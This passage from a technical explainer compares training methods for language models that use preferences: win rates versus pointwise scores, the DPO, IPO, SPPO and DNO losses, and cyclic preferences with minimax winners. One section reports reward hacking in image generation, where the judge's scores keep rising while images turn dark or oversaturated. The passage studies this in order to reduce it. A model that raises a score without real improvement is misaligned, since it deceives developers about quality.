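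The teaching environment has no true reward, but it allows a similar comparison. Lang and colleagues trained one teacher with a pointwise reward model that scored whole conversations and another with direct preferences, using nearly the same procedure otherwise. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the preference-trained teacher beat the reward-trained one by 71% to 29% at the smaller model size and by 86% to 14% at the larger. Gemini Ultra had also supplied the training preferences. The preference-trained teacher's opponent in training was a mixture of the current and anchor policies. With a smaller judge, the preference-trained teacher beat the reward-trained one by 59% to 41% with the mixture and by 57% to 43% without it, so the mixture made little difference by that measure. The two judges' figures aren't directly comparable.

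Swamy and colleagues also had a known reward in their control tasks, and used it to label pairs of trajectories. They compared SPO, which uses win rates directly, with a method that repeatedly refits a reward model as new comparisons arrive. With correct labels, SPO needed less experience to learn. When they flipped some labels at random, the two methods performed about equally well, though SPO did not need a reward model.

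It makes sense that noise would reduce SPO's lead. Random errors pull every win rate towards one half, which makes it harder to tell good rollouts from bad ones with only a few comparisons. A reward model can average out errors over all its training labels, while a rollout's win rate depends only on that rollout's comparisons.

SPO also learned a task that required earning as much reward as possible in the first three quarters of a trajectory without exceeding a limit in the last quarter. No single step shows whether a trajectory has met this goal. The result supports judging whole trajectories, but not necessarily comparing them, since a judge that scores each whole trajectory on its own could apply the same rule.

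### When scores in a group are almost equal

In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 10, larger differences in reward produced larger updates. GRPO removes this connection by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / std(r)

Four images that score 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.699 therefore get the same advantages as four that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. If the judge's scores vary by 0.001 only because of noise, the model still receives a full-sized update.

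In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage and blame it for reward hacking in image generation. Reward hacking means raising a score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. When they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on scores from the judge UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another judge, HPSv2, the images became oversaturated, and their quality collapsed around step 160 even though the scores were still rising.

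Wang and colleagues' alternative generates eight images per prompt, has a pairwise judge compare every pair, and uses each image's win rate as its reward. The judge is a different model from UnifiedReward, so better results could come from either the judge or the use of win rates. To separate the two, they also trained a version that converted UnifiedReward's pointwise scores into win rates, counting the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner.

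| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Both benchmarks test whether images match their prompts. Wang and colleagues created UniGenBench themselves, while GenEval is an independent test.

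In sample images compared during training, converting the scores to win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, even with the same judge. The gain on the benchmarks was small. On UniGenBench it was 0.70 of the 5.84 points that separate the pointwise version from the full pairwise method, so most of the improvement came with the change of judge.

The illusory advantage can't fully explain the reduced drift, because Wang and colleagues also divide win rates by their standard deviation, so the average squared advantage in a group is always 1, whether the rewards are scores or win rates. Comparing the scores can also exaggerate tiny differences, since an image scoring 0.701 gets a full win over one scoring 0.700.

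Using win rates changes how the update is distributed within the group. Suppose seven images have scores from 0.700 to 0.706, in steps of 0.001, and the eighth scores 0.750. With normalised scores, the outlier gets an advantage of 2.63 and all the others get negative advantages, even the second best, at −0.18. With normalised win rates, the outlier gets 1.53 and the second best gets 1.09, so the model learns from several good images instead of mainly imitating one. If the judge gave the outlier its high score for being unusually dark, this would slow the model's drift toward dark images. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

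Random errors by the pairwise judge did limited harm. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the verdicts, the UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still above the 63.62 from pointwise scoring.

Training can also combine comparisons with scores. Adding a pointwise reward for how well an image matches its prompt raised the pairwise method's UniGenBench score to 70.02. Image quality fell slightly, but the model showed no obvious reward hacking. All these results are for single images, and a judge's scores for long conversations may not cluster in the same way.

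### The case for pointwise scoring

Pointwise scoring needs one judgment per rollout, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the group size. Wang and colleagues found that, with eight images per prompt, computing rewards took 3 seconds per training step for pointwise scores and 7 seconds for all-pairs comparisons. With 16 images, the times rose to 5 and 22 seconds.

The difference is larger in absolute terms when the judge writes out its reasoning. *IRPM* trains a judge on human comparisons but has it write a critique and a score for one response at a time. With eight responses per prompt, this judge made eight judgments, while a pairwise alternative that compared each response with four others made 32. Judging took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1, another pairwise judge. Training the *IRPM* judge took 22 hours longer, but the reinforcement learning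 that followed took 61 hours less.

Developers can use the calls they save by scoring rollouts individually to score larger groups. Comparing every pair among eight rollouts takes 28 calls, which would be enough to score 28 rollouts individually. This is most useful when rollouts are short. If an agent works for an hour on each task, generating another 20 rollouts could take far more compute than the comparisons.

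Scoring responses separately needn't make a judge much less accurate. *IRPM* trained three kinds of judge from the same 32-billion-parameter model and the same 21,000 human comparisons. Averaged over two benchmarks, the pairwise judge was right 77.7% of the time and the pointwise judge 77.1%. A conventional Bradley-Terry reward model, which outputs a number without written reasoning, reached 71.6%. In a smaller version of the pointwise judge, removing the written critique lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 71.6%. So when a pairwise judge beats a conventional reward model, part of its lead may come from reasoning in writing rather than from seeing two responses.

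The best pairwise judges still outperform the pointwise judge. Across four benchmarks, the strongest pairwise judge averaged 81.8%, compared with 77.2% for the pointwise judge. Averaging eight scores for each response raised the pointwise judge to 81.4%, but this requires eight times as many judgments and removes much of its efficiency advantage.

In the training experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model began with 47.9% accuracy on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Training with the pointwise judge raised this to 54.0%. Averaging four scores per response raised it to 56.6%, which was better than training with RM-R1 on the same computing budget. These questions have right answers, so a judge can assess a response without seeing another. In the ArenaRL experiments, comparisons had a large advantage on open-ended tasks such as travel planning, but the pairwise judge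 also saw more of each rollout.

A pointwise score can also be reused, whereas a win rate goes out of date as the model changes. With a fixed pointwise judge, a developer can score a transcript once and compare that score with the scores of transcripts from hundreds of rounds later. The average score can show progress that a win rate against the current snapshot can't. Comparing scores across different inputs is riskier, because a judge trained only on comparisons within each input hasn't learned which inputs should score higher.

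Bai and colleagues address bunched scores by improving the judge. Their pointwise judge for images writes criteria for the particular case, checks the image against them, and then gives a score. They trained it first on annotated examples and then on about 4,000 pairs of images. The obvious reward for learning from pairs follows the Bradley-Terry formula, but they found that this reward keeps increasing as the gap between the two scores widens, even when the scores are already in the right order. The scores moved towards the ends of the scale, leaving little room for distinctions in between. The *IRPM* experiments had a similar problem, and training collapsed.

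The solution was to give the judge a reward of 1 if its score for the better image exceeds the worse image's average score by a set margin, and 0 otherwise. When it scores the worse image, it earns the 1 if that score falls below the better image's average by the same margin. With a margin of 0.05 and an average of 0.60 for the worse image, scores of 0.66 and 0.95 for the better image both earn a reward of 1, so the judge learns to rank the images correctly without having to exaggerate the difference.

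Bai and colleagues then used their judge to train an image-editing model. After 300 steps, the standard deviation of scores within a group had fallen by 14.9%, compared with 50.5% with EditScore, an existing pointwise judge eight times as large. So pointwise scores don't have to bunch together as quickly as they did with EditScore. But the greater spread didn't lead to clearly better edits. The model's score on the ImgEdit benchmark rose from 4.30 to 4.52 with their judge and to 4.51 with EditScore.

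Pointwise scores from the new judge also improved FLUX.1-dev, the image generator that Wang and colleagues trained with comparisons. Its GenEval score rose from 66% to 73% with pointwise scores and from 62.9% to 70.5% in the pairwise experiment. Pointwise scores from a well-trained judge can therefore produce a gain of about the same size. The starting scores and training methods differed, so these results don't show which approach is better.

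## How does this differ from DPO and other losses on pairs?

Scoring rollouts individually and comparing them with references both require a judge throughout training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) requires only a stored set of pairs in which someone has already marked the winner. It trains the model on these pairs with an ordinary loss, much like supervised fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from the standard RLHF objective.

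### Deriving the DPO loss

Standard RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

E[ r(τ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ μ)

When an interaction is a single answer, the best policy has a closed form:

π*(τ) = μ(τ) · exp( r(τ) / β ) / Z, where Z = Σ μ(τ) · exp( r(τ) / β )

The normaliser Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy π* maximises the objective because the objective equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

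Suppose again that the anchor policy gives each of two replies a probability of 0.5, the replies score 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Then exp(r/β) is 7.39 for the better reply and 1 for the other, Z is 4.19, and the best policy chooses the better reply 88% of the time. With real replies, nobody can compute Z, because it sums over every text the model could write.

DPO avoids this problem by solving the formula for the reward:

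r(τ) = β · ℓ(τ) + β · log Z, where ℓ(τ) = log( π*(τ) / μ(τ) )

In the example, the better reply's reward is 0.28 + 0.72 = 1, and the other's is −0.72 + 0.72 = 0. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards. The term with Z depends only on the input, so it is the same for both replies and cancels.

The last step is to put the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* and measure how well its log-ratios predict the recorded verdicts. With τ⁺ for the winner, τ⁻ for the loser and σ for the logistic function, the loss is

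loss = −log σ( β · ℓ(τ⁺) − β · ℓ(τ⁻) )

At the start of training the model usually equals the anchor policy, so both log-ratios are zero and the predicted chance of the right winner is ½. One gradient step then moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ( β · ℓ(τ⁻) − β · ℓ(τ⁺) ) · ( ∇ log π_θ(τ⁺) − ∇ log π_θ(τ⁻) )

The σ factor is the probability of the wrong outcome implied by the model's log-ratios. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once the winner leads by 2, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause a language model to degenerate. In their 2023 tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or improved on RLHF with PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

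### What DPO does without

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs while the model changes. The original recipe samples both answers in each pair from the anchor policy, but developers often reuse public datasets of answers from other models. With reference rollouts, the current model generates new transcripts each round, and these receive new verdicts.

The loss also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, while a win rate can be computed from any judge's verdicts. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when this assumption is false, provided that a best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward exists. In that case, errors in the fit affect both methods.

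DPO's "reference model" is an anchor policy, needed only for the probabilities μ(τ⁺) and μ(τ⁻).

Finally, DPO has no external score for a new rollout. If the model writes a transcript during training, a developer can compute β · ℓ(τ) for it, but this number measures only how much more likely training has already made that transcript. Someone still has to compare the transcript with another to learn whether it is any good.

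### The same first step

Despite these differences, the two methods can begin in exactly the same direction. Suppose that both members of each DPO pair come from the snapshot π_k, that the snapshot is also the anchor policy, and that training starts there. All log-ratios are then zero, so DPO's expected first step is

(β/2) · E[ ∇ log π_θ(τ⁺) − ∇ log π_θ(τ⁻) ]

Call the two rollouts τ and τ' before the judge decides. With probability P(τ, τ') the first is the winner, and otherwise it is the loser, so the step equals

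(β/2) · E[ ( 2P(τ, τ') − 1 ) · ( ∇ log π_θ(τ) − ∇ log π_θ(τ') ) ]

Exchanging τ and τ' reverses the sign of both brackets, which means that the two gradient terms contribute equally. Keeping one and doubling it gives

2β · E[ ( P(τ, τ') − ½ ) · ∇ log π_θ(τ) ] = 2β · E[ ( w_k(τ) − ½ ) · ∇ log π_θ(τ) ]

This is 2β times the gradient of the win rate against the snapshot. The KL penalty adds nothing yet, because its gradient is zero where the model equals the anchor policy.

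The methods part once the model has moved. Let ŵ(τ) be the win rate against the snapshot that the model's own log-ratios predict for a rollout. DPO's expected step becomes

2β · E[ ( w_k(τ) − ŵ(τ) ) · ∇ log π_θ(τ) ], with τ drawn from π_k

while the reference-rollout gradient is

E[ ( w_k(τ) − ½ − β · ℓ(τ) ) · ∇ log π_θ(τ) ], with τ drawn from π_θ

DPO keeps pushing the model until the predicted win rates match the judge's. The reference-rollout objective stops when any further gain in win rate would be smaller than the added KL penalty. In the router example, with a snapshot that asks half the time and β = 0.5, this objective is highest when the model asks 69% of the time. At that point DPO still pushes three quarters as hard as at the start, and it stops only when the model asks 99% of the time. DPO would need a β of about 2.7 to stop at 69%, so the same β can hold the model much closer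 to the snapshot under one method than under the other.

### DPO over many turns

The DPO loss extends to conversations because the probabilities of the user's replies and the tools' results are the same under π_θ and μ. They cancel in the log-ratio, which leaves a sum over the model's own outputs:

ℓ(τ) = Σₜ log( π_θ(yₜ | hₜ) / μ(yₜ | hₜ) )

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this trajectory-level loss for an agent that plans and calls tools. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) likewise leaves text from the environment out of the loss. It uses DPO partly because data collection and training can then run on different machines.

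The closed-form optimum causes more trouble than the loss. For whole interactions it would be

p*(τ | x) = p_μ(τ | x) · exp( r(τ) / β ) / Z

which reweights complete interactions, including the user's side of them. Suppose an assistant always asks the same question, and half of users give a useful reply. Interactions with a useful reply score 1 and the others 0. With β = 0.5, the formula calls for a useful reply in 88% of interactions. No policy can achieve this, because the assistant's behaviour is already fixed and the rest depends on the user. The problem disappears if users and tools always respond to the same message in the same way, since the model's outputs then determine the whole interaction.

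When users are unpredictable, DPO can favour a different behaviour from RLHF. The car dealer from the earlier example has a safe strategy that always earns 3 and a risky one that averages 4 but often earns nothing. If the anchor policy uses each strategy half the time and β = 0.5, maximising reward under the KL penalty leads the dealer to take the risk 88% of the time, because the risky strategy earns more on average. But DPO's log-ratios can depend only on the strategy, not on how the customer happens to respond, and the safe strategy wins 57% of comparisons under the logistic measure. DPO therefore chooses the safe strategy 64% of the time. Preferences between individual conversations follow Bradley-Terry exactly here, so more data wouldn't make DPO agree with RLHF.

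Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, approach the difficulty from the normaliser. If the optimum is written turn by turn, each situation has its own Z, and two interactions that pass through different situations no longer cancel each other's. Their method, DMPO, replaces the usual constraint on the policy with one on how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. The normaliser is then the same everywhere and cancels again. DMPO also corrects for length, because a ten-turn interaction adds up more log-ratios than a three-turn one. The resulting loss gives each turn a weight αₜ:

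loss = −log σ( β · Σₜ αₜ · ℓₜ(τ⁺) − β · Σₜ αₜ · ℓₜ(τ⁻) )

where ℓₜ is the log-ratio for a single turn. This makes the loss computable, but it doesn't guarantee that a policy can reach the new optimum. A model controls what it does in each situation, whereas how often the situations arise also depends on the user. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to agents that work in a computer's command line, pairing a higher-scoring run with a lower-scoring one from the same environment.

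Another approach is to compare shorter stretches of an interaction. *SDPO* (2025), a method for social dialogue, finds the turn where a conversation goes wrong, produces a better continuation and trains on a segment of one or more turns from each version. In its experiments, ordinary DPO on the first differing turn had almost no effect on the probabilities of later turns, which suggests why a segment works better than a single turn. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also describes HPL, which divides long tasks into groups of related actions.

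### IPO: beating a fixed competitor

Azar and colleagues' Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) keeps DPO's stored pairs but drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. Its objective is the same as the one used with reference rollouts, except that it compares the model with ν, the fixed policy that produced the stored data, instead of with the model's latest snapshot.

The best policy multiplies each anchor probability by exp( w_ν(τ) / β ), where w_ν(τ) is the win rate against ν, and then normalises. From this formula Azar and colleagues derive a squared loss for each recorded pair:

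loss = ( ℓ(τ⁺) − ℓ(τ⁻) − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.5, the loss pulls the winner's log-ratio towards exactly 1 above the loser's. In the router example, if ν also asks half the time, asking wins 90% of the mixed pairs and loses 10%. The average target is 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 1 = 0.8, which makes the model ask 69% of the time, the same rate as under the reference-rollout objective.

The finite target matters most when one side always wins. Under Bradley-Terry, always winning implies an infinite difference in reward, so DPO pushes the model towards choosing the winner every time, whatever the value of β. Under IPO, the model would ask 73% of the time at β = 0.5 and 52% at β = 5. In small datasets, one side often wins every comparison even when the true preference is weaker. For example, an answer with an 80% chance of winning each comparison will win three independent comparisons 51% of the time.

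Azar and colleagues tested this with three options, A, B and C, and three recorded verdicts: A over B, B over C and A over C. DPO converged on always choosing A at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the anchor policy when the penalty was strong. They argue that standard RLHF partly avoids the problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. Their illustrative experiments used only a few options and no language models.

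*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, by Calandriello, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces IPO's stored pairs with pairs sampled from the current model. A preference model labels the pairs, and a stop-gradient excludes the sampling from the derivative. The expected update points in the same direction as self-play against the current model throughout training, not just on the first step. This method, online IPO, therefore optimises the same regularised game as training on reference rollouts. Its individual updates differ because each label changes the probabilities of both transcripts in a pair, which can reduce noise.

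Online DPO doesn't have this property. With two possible behaviours, its solution matches the regularised game's only if the judge has no preference between them. In the router example, online DPO would still end at 99%.

Calandriello and colleagues compared online methods on news summarisation, using a 770-million-parameter model, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO's summaries beat those from online DPO in 60.8% of comparisons, those from reward-based reinforcement learning in 79.1%, and those from a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD in 62.1%. Online IPO and Nash-MD have closely related objectives, so differences in sampling, noise and tuning can also matter.

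### Two methods in between

Self-Play Preference Optimization, or SPPO, calculates win rates against a snapshot but trains on them with a regression loss. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed it independently of Swamy and colleagues, whose SPO has the same full name. (This Wu is also not the lead author of the P3O paper.)

SPPO starts from a rule for solving two-player games, which makes each response more likely in proportion to the exponential of its win rate:

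π_{k+1}(τ) = π_k(τ) · exp( η · w_k(τ) ) / Z

where η sets the size of the step. Taking logarithms gives a target for each response's log-ratio. Unlike DPO and IPO, SPPO doesn't subtract one response from another to remove Z. It approximates log Z by η/2, so the loss for a single response is

( log( π_θ(τ) / π_k(τ) ) − η · ( w_k(τ) − ½ ) )²

A response that wins half its comparisons should keep the same probability. In the router example with η = 2, the target log-ratios are +0.4 for asking and −0.4 for answering directly. The model can't meet both targets, because the two probabilities would add up to 1.08. The best compromise is to ask 68% of the time, close to the 69% that the exact rule gives. The next round measures log-ratios from the new snapshot, so the model can keep changing, whereas a fixed anchor policy would limit how far it could change.

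DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. With β = 1, the loss is the same whether the winner becomes 65% more likely and the loser 39% less likely, or the winner becomes 63% less likely and the loser 86% less likely. SPPO rules out the second outcome by giving each response its own target. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* addresses the same problem in multi-turn DPO by adding an ordinary supervised loss on the winning trajectories.

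The regression target is only as accurate as the win rate it uses. *S-SPPO* points out that SPPO uses the judge's margin without correction, and adjusts the margin according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues trained two small models on about 60,000 prompts, using a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters as the judge. On the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, both models' length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo rose by more than 11 points, and the better model reached 38.8%.

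*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also defines reward as the win rate against the current policy. It trains the model's log-ratios to predict the difference between two responses' win rates. If asking has a win rate of 0.7 and answering directly 0.3, the target probability is σ(0.4), or 0.60. This part of the method has a convergence proof like the one for SPO.

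The version that Rosset and colleagues ran is closer to DPO. In each round, they sampled several responses from the current model, added one from a stronger teacher, and had a language model rate them all. They then trained on pairs with a large rating gap using the DPO loss, with the snapshot as the anchor policy. So this version doesn't calculate win rates against reference rollouts, and the convergence proof doesn't cover it.

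| Method | Source of training rollouts | Signal for the update | Log-ratio measured from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored pairs | Which response won | Fixed anchor policy |
| IPO | Stored pairs | Which response won, with a finite target | Fixed anchor policy |
| Online IPO | Current model | The same, from fresh comparisons | Fixed anchor policy |
| SPPO | Snapshot, new each round | Win rate against the snapshot | Snapshot |
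| DNO in practice | Snapshot and a teacher, new each round | Pairs with a large gap in rating | Snapshot |
| Policy gradient with reference rollouts | Snapshot, new each round | Win rate against the snapshot | Fixed anchor policy, in the KL penalty |

### The 2026 study of Direct Nash Optimization

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, November 2026) reports an independent reimplementation of practical DNO. The experiments date from 2024, so the models are old, but the study tests parts of the method separately.

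They divided about 64,000 prompts into three sets, one per round. For each prompt, the model in training wrote five responses and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6. A response with at least 5 points could serve as a winner, normally against responses rated at least two points lower. Each round also reused some pairs from earlier ones. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge:

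| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.7% | 5.4% |
| DPO on stored pairs | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |

The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored above the 70-billion-parameter version, at 41.4%. But GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, so part of the gain may come from learning to write like GPT-4o. The average answer also grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral, and the correction for length may not work well on answers that long.

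When a larger open model from the same family as the trained model replaced GPT-4o as the rater, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%. This shows that the ratings needn't come from a proprietary model, but GPT-4o still judged the final test, so its possible bias remains.

In a separate set of Llama runs, the full method scored 43.9%, compared with 37.0% without the teacher's responses and 35.2% when the teacher's response always counted as the winner. Always favouring the teacher probably lowered the score because it penalises the model's own answers even when they are better. By the third round, GPT-4o rated the model's answers slightly above its own on average. In runs that began with supervised fine-tuning, dropping the pairs from earlier rounds lowered the score from 44.9% to 35.0%.

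The number of samples per prompt mattered much less. One, three, five and seven samples all gave scores between 43.9% and 46.0%. These settings also produced very different numbers of training pairs. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few points may be chance. Their SPPO and online DPO runs, which had little tuning, ended up scoring below the starting model, and Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusions about those methods from these runs.

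A full training run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs and used about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. Each call rated all six responses to a prompt. Comparing every pair separately would have taken 15 calls per prompt, or nearly a million in total.

### Does sampling from the current model help?

Theory gives good reason to doubt that online DPO has an advantage over offline DPO. Calandriello and colleagues prove that if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of both. In many experiments, the online judge is itself a model trained on the same stored comparisons that offline DPO uses, so its judgments of new samples add no information about what people prefer.

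However, the shared solution may not be the only one, because offline DPO constrains only the responses in its data. Suppose the stored router transcripts show the assistant either asking questions that lead to a solution or answering directly, but never asking a question and then ignoring the reply. With β = 1, DPO fits the data perfectly if the model does the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. It fits equally well if the model does them 9% and 1% of the time and ignores the user's reply in the other 90%. A model that samples its own rollouts would soon produce this third behaviour, and the judge could mark it down.

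Online versions of both DPO and IPO clearly outperformed offline ones in the summarisation experiments. Calandriello and colleagues note that the setting strongly favoured online training, because the starting model could write good summaries. Tsai and colleagues report two related findings from other work. In 2024, Tang and others found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the data fully explained the online advantage, and that sampling from the current policy seemed decisive. In 2025, Lanchantin and others found that refreshing the sampling model every few updates worked about as well as refreshing it constantly, and much better than offline training. This supports using a snapshot for a whole batch.

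Online training may keep its remaining advantage because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Telling whether a support conversation solved the user's problem takes less knowledge than solving it. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to train a good judge but not to train a good policy directly. Online training uses the comparisons to train the judge, then searches for responses that the judge scores highly. In DPO, the policy's own log-ratios serve as the judge, so the policy must learn both tasks at once. If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

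The DNO study doesn't settle the dispute. One round of DNO scored two points higher than three epochs of offline DPO. But without the teacher's responses, three rounds of sampling from the current model reached 37.0%, the same as offline DPO. The two runs used different data and amounts of training. A fair test would be to train offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round, with the same number of updates. Tsai and colleagues list this among the experiments they didn't run.

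## What does training settle on when preferences run in circles?

DPO and ordinary reward models assume that preferences come from hidden scores. Win rates don't need that assumption, so a trainer can still compute them when preferences form a circle and no output is best. It is less obvious whether training converges in that case, and what it converges to if it does.

Circles can arise even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of raters compare tutoring sessions built around a discussion (A), a lecture (B) or exercises (C):

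| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two thirds. Munos and colleagues give an equivalent example with three people.

No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

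Small changes in the sizes of the groups then have large effects. If group 1 makes up 36% of raters and the others 32% each, A wins 52% of its comparisons on average, B 50% and C 48%. Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces these averages, so A gets the highest score. Without a KL penalty, training would make the model always choose A, although 64% of raters prefer C to A. If group 1 shrinks to 30% and the others grow to 35% each, the model would always choose C instead.

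### The minimax winner

Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, has long dealt with such cases. An option that beats every other option by majority is a Condorcet winner, and a circle has none. In work that Swamy and colleagues trace back to 1965, theorists proposed choosing at random, with probabilities such that no alternative beats the resulting lottery more than half the time. For a generative model, the lottery is a policy:

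π* = the policy that maximises, over π, the minimum over π' of P(π, π')

where P(π, π') is the win rate of π against π'. An opponent can always copy π and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than ½. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some policy does guarantee ½. This policy is the minimax winner, and two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium: neither can gain by switching.

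In a three-way circle, the minimax winner chooses each option in proportion to the strength of the preference between the other two. When the three groups of raters make up 36%, 32% and 32% of the total, it chooses A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%. When they make up 30%, 35% and 35%, it chooses A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%. These shares change gradually as the group sizes change, whereas the highest-scoring option switches abruptly from A to C. When a Condorcet winner exists, the minimax winner always chooses it.

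Randomising is still a crude way to handle disagreement, because a student who wants a discussion gets one only about a third of the time. If the teacher can ask how the student likes to learn, it can give them their first choice, and the circle no longer matters. Some circles therefore reflect missing information about the user. The minimax winner also isn't guaranteed to offer variety. If half the raters prefer one of two options and half prefer the other, every policy wins exactly half the time, including one that always picks the same option.

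### How the update behaves on a circle

On the −1-to-1 scale, suppose that A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. A snapshot plays them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their scores against that snapshot are

A: 0.3 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.2

B: 0.6 · (−1) + 0.1 · 1 = −0.5

C: 0.6 · 1 + 0.3 · (−1) = 0.3

C has the highest score because the snapshot mostly produces A, which C beats. If the update multiplies each probability by the exponential of its score and then normalises, the new probabilities are 0.70 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.13 for C. C's probability has grown by 29% and A's by 16%. As A becomes more common, C's advantage grows until C becomes the most common. B then gains because it beats C, and A gains after that because it beats B. If each had a probability of one third, all three scores would be zero and the update would change nothing.

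Beating the latest snapshot therefore doesn't prove general progress. Suppose training is aggressive enough to find the best reply to the previous model in each round. If the first model always plays A, the second always plays C, the third always plays B, and the fourth always plays A again. The fourth model is identical to the first, even though each new model beats its predecessor every time.

Smaller steps don't remove the problem. The product of the three probabilities is largest, at 0.037, when they are equal. In the example, one step lowers it from 0.018 to 0.016, so the policy moves further from the minimax winner in KL divergence. Every step of this kind lowers the product unless the policy is already at the minimax winner, so the policy spirals outwards.

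The average policy over rounds can still converge. In the aggressive version, averaging the policies from any three consecutive rounds gives each response a probability of exactly one third, although each policy on its own is completely predictable.

### Why one model is enough

Game theorists usually find an equilibrium by training two players against each other, but Swamy and colleagues prove that preference training needs only one. If two models start out identical and use the same update rule, antisymmetry gives them the same scores, so they remain identical after every round. The trainer can therefore drop one model and use a snapshot of the other as the opponent.

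The theorem applies to any no-regret algorithm. Regret is the total amount by which the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, would have outscored the policies used in training. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret divided by the number of rounds T approaches zero as T grows. Gradient methods with suitable step sizes meet this condition.

The core of the proof is short. Let S be the preference on the −1-to-1 scale and let π̄ be the average of the T policies. Each policy scores zero against itself, so for any rival π,

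S(π, π̄) = (1/T) · Σ [ S(π, π_k) − S(π_k, π_k) ] ≤ Reg(T) / T

where Reg(T) is the regret. No rival can beat the average policy by more than the regret per round, which approaches zero. If one policy beats all others by a clear margin, the method finds it faster, with an error that falls roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T. Preparing for circles therefore doesn't have to slow training when there are none.

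To use the average policy, a developer would have to store every snapshot and pick one at random for each interaction. The practical version of SPO instead keeps the snapshot that does best on validation data, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a circular preference over directions. A run lost to runs that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, and within a slice the run that ended further from the centre won. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles with an average radius of 10. Averaged over training, the policy covered all directions, as the minimax winner should, but at any one moment it favoured a particular direction.

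### Reward-based training and DPO can miss it

Swamy and colleagues also prove that standard RLHF and DPO don't always find the minimax winner. In their counterexample, A beats B 70% of the time, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The minimax winner assigns probability 5/12 each to A and B and 1/6 to C.

An exact Bradley-Terry fit scores B at 0.42, C at 0 and A at −0.42. If the anchor policy plays all three equally often, RLHF then plays B most and A least, however strong the KL penalty. The minimax winner plays A as often as B, so RLHF does not reach it. The published proof uses simplified scores in which A and C tie, but those scores also rule out the minimax winner. The proof also shows that playing all three equally always has a lower DPO loss than the minimax winner, so DPO never settles on the minimax winner.

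Refitting the reward model throughout training might avoid this problem. A result from Munos and colleagues implies that a perfect fit to the current policy's rollouts reproduces their win rates against that policy, so the reward model ranks them in the same order as SPO. Swamy and colleagues tested this possibility with three options and groups of raters of various sizes. SPO's average came very close to the minimax winner, while the policy trained on a continually refitted reward model usually ended up choosing a single option.

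### How a KL penalty stops the circling

Developers want to deploy one model, so they need the last policy to converge, not just the average of the policies over training. A KL penalty can achieve this by pulling each update back towards a fixed anchor policy.

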